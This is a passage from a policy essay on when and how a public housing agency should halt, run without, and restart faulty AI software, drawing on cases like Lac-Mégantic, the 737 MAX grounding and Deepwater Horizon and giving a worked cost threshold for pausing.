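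Officials also need to know what keeps a halted system safe. In July 2013 a crew parked a freight train carrying crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. The hand brakes alone could not hold it, and the air brakes depended on a running locomotive. After a fire, firefighters shut that locomotive down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. The housing agency's fallback could fail similarly if staff need the provider's software to open applicants' files.

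Perez thinks hospitals, banks and utilities should have to keep up a defined minimum of essential services during an AI-related interruption. At the housing agency, existing payments could continue while the three reviewers decided the most urgent new applications by hand. At 15 minutes per file, they could decide 1,800 a month.

Continuing payments at the old rate would overpay people whose income had risen. If the agency later demanded the money back, the safeguard would leave people in debt who had done nothing wrong. The agency should decide before any pause which overpayments it will write off. Staff also need regular practice at deciding cases without the software, which costs money even when nothing goes wrong.

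Perez would also require a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effects, so that someone has time to intervene, but only for actions harmful enough to justify waiting. The housing agency could wait five days before suspending a payment but release new grants immediately. The delay helps only if someone checks the planned suspensions during those five days.

### Starting again after a stop

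Aviation offers the clearest example of restart conditions. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. The grounding order set no return date and did not require the accident investigation to finish first. The regulator lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying corrections that each aircraft had to receive before flying again. It had handled battery failures on the Boeing 787 similarly in 2013, requiring operators to modify the battery system before further flights.

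The housing agency's equivalent would be a correct rerun of last month's back-pay cases. But aviation has a regulator separate from the airlines, while the agency would be certifying software it needs, so someone outside the benefits team should choose the test cases and include some the provider hasn't seen. A correct rerun wouldn't rule out every other fault, but if the agency demanded proof that none remained, it could never restart the software, and managers who expected that might never order a pause. The agency could instead bring the software back in stages, starting with applicants who have no back pay.

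Perez proposes that each emergency order against an AI infrastructure company expire after a short period unless the authority shows that it is still necessary. This makes sense when a government halts somebody else's service, but it would be a poor rule for an agency pausing its own system, because faulty software could restart if an official missed a deadline.

### Contract rights

Sidney wants contracts to give agencies usable logs, notice of changes, testing information, explanations that staff can use, and rights to intervene. AI Forum New Zealand similarly advises organisations to put their oversight requirements in system design or procurement documents. Perez would go further and give users of high-risk AI a legal right to access the provider's documented test procedures.

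After signing the contract for the federal disaster-planning tool, the agency could not require the vendor to test it further. This case shows the harm a missing clause can do, but not whether agencies with better contracts stop faulty systems sooner.

A provider may refuse such terms or charge more for them, especially if the agency is small. The provider may also depend on a cloud company and a model developer that never signed the agency's contract. The security firms, internet registries and service providers that contained the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, relied on voluntary cooperation. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The housing agency's contract should therefore require the provider to obtain matching commitments from its own suppliers. It should also set a time limit, such as one hour to switch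 the software off for a single group of applicants.

### When a stop is worth its cost

After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the order treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the government issued a second order with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico. A 2018 law article that Perez cites estimates that roughly 60,000 jobs were lost, although any such estimate depends on what would have happened without the halt.

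A manager who suspects a fault can make two mistakes. She may halt a sound system or leave a faulty one running. Let *p* be the probability that the system is faulty, *C* the cost of halting a sound system, and *L* the net harm avoided by halting a faulty one, after subtracting the cost of the halt. If she stops the system, the expected benefit is *pL* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. She should stop when

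*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose a full pause of the housing software costs €200,000 if it proves unnecessary and avoids a net €1.8 million of harm if the fault is real. The threshold probability that the fault is real is 200,000 / 2,000,000, or 10%. At 10%, the expected benefit and the expected cost of pausing are both €180,000.

The threshold depends heavily on how the agency has prepared. The table assumes that an unchecked fault causes €2 million of harm, that any of the three pauses would prevent all of it, and that a pause costs the same whether or not the fault is real.

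| Type of pause | *C* | *L* | Stop when the probability of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only applicants with back pay | €20,000 | €1.98 million | 1% |
| Everyone, with a working fallback | €200,000 | €1.8 million | 10% |
| Everyone, with no fallback | €900,000 | €1.1 million | 45% |

An agency without a fallback would need to believe there was almost a 50% chance of a fault before halting the software for everyone. If it could pause the software only for applicants with back pay, a slight suspicion of a fault in those cases would be enough.

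To use the threshold, the manager must estimate how likely a fault is. Suppose one provider update in twenty introduces a serious fault that raises the error rate from 4% to 6%. Pausing at 18 errors in 300 files catches such a fault about half the time and gives a false alarm in about 6% of normal months. Over 1,000 updates, there would be about 25 correct alarms and 57 false ones, so an alarm means about a 30% chance of a fault. That is well above the 10% threshold, so the manager should pause the software even though about 70% of alarms will be false.

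Accepting seven false alarms in ten may be right on average but still hard for an official to defend, because the disruption from a pause is visible and she can be blamed for it, while the harm from an undetected fault is spread among applicants who may never complain. Repeated false alarms could also lead staff to ignore the real ones, and the agency should include that risk in *C*.

The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. Checking another 300 files before deciding might be better than stopping immediately if it takes a day, but not if it takes a month. The estimates of *C* and *L* will be rough, and officials who want to keep the software can inflate one and shrink the other. Officials should therefore agree on the figures before a fault appears, and ask people who represent applicants how much harm a wrongful refusal does.

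Some decisions to stop shouldn't depend on this calculation. If the agency learns that its method is unlawful, as Australian officials did with income averaging, it is not entitled to continue, even if *C* is high.
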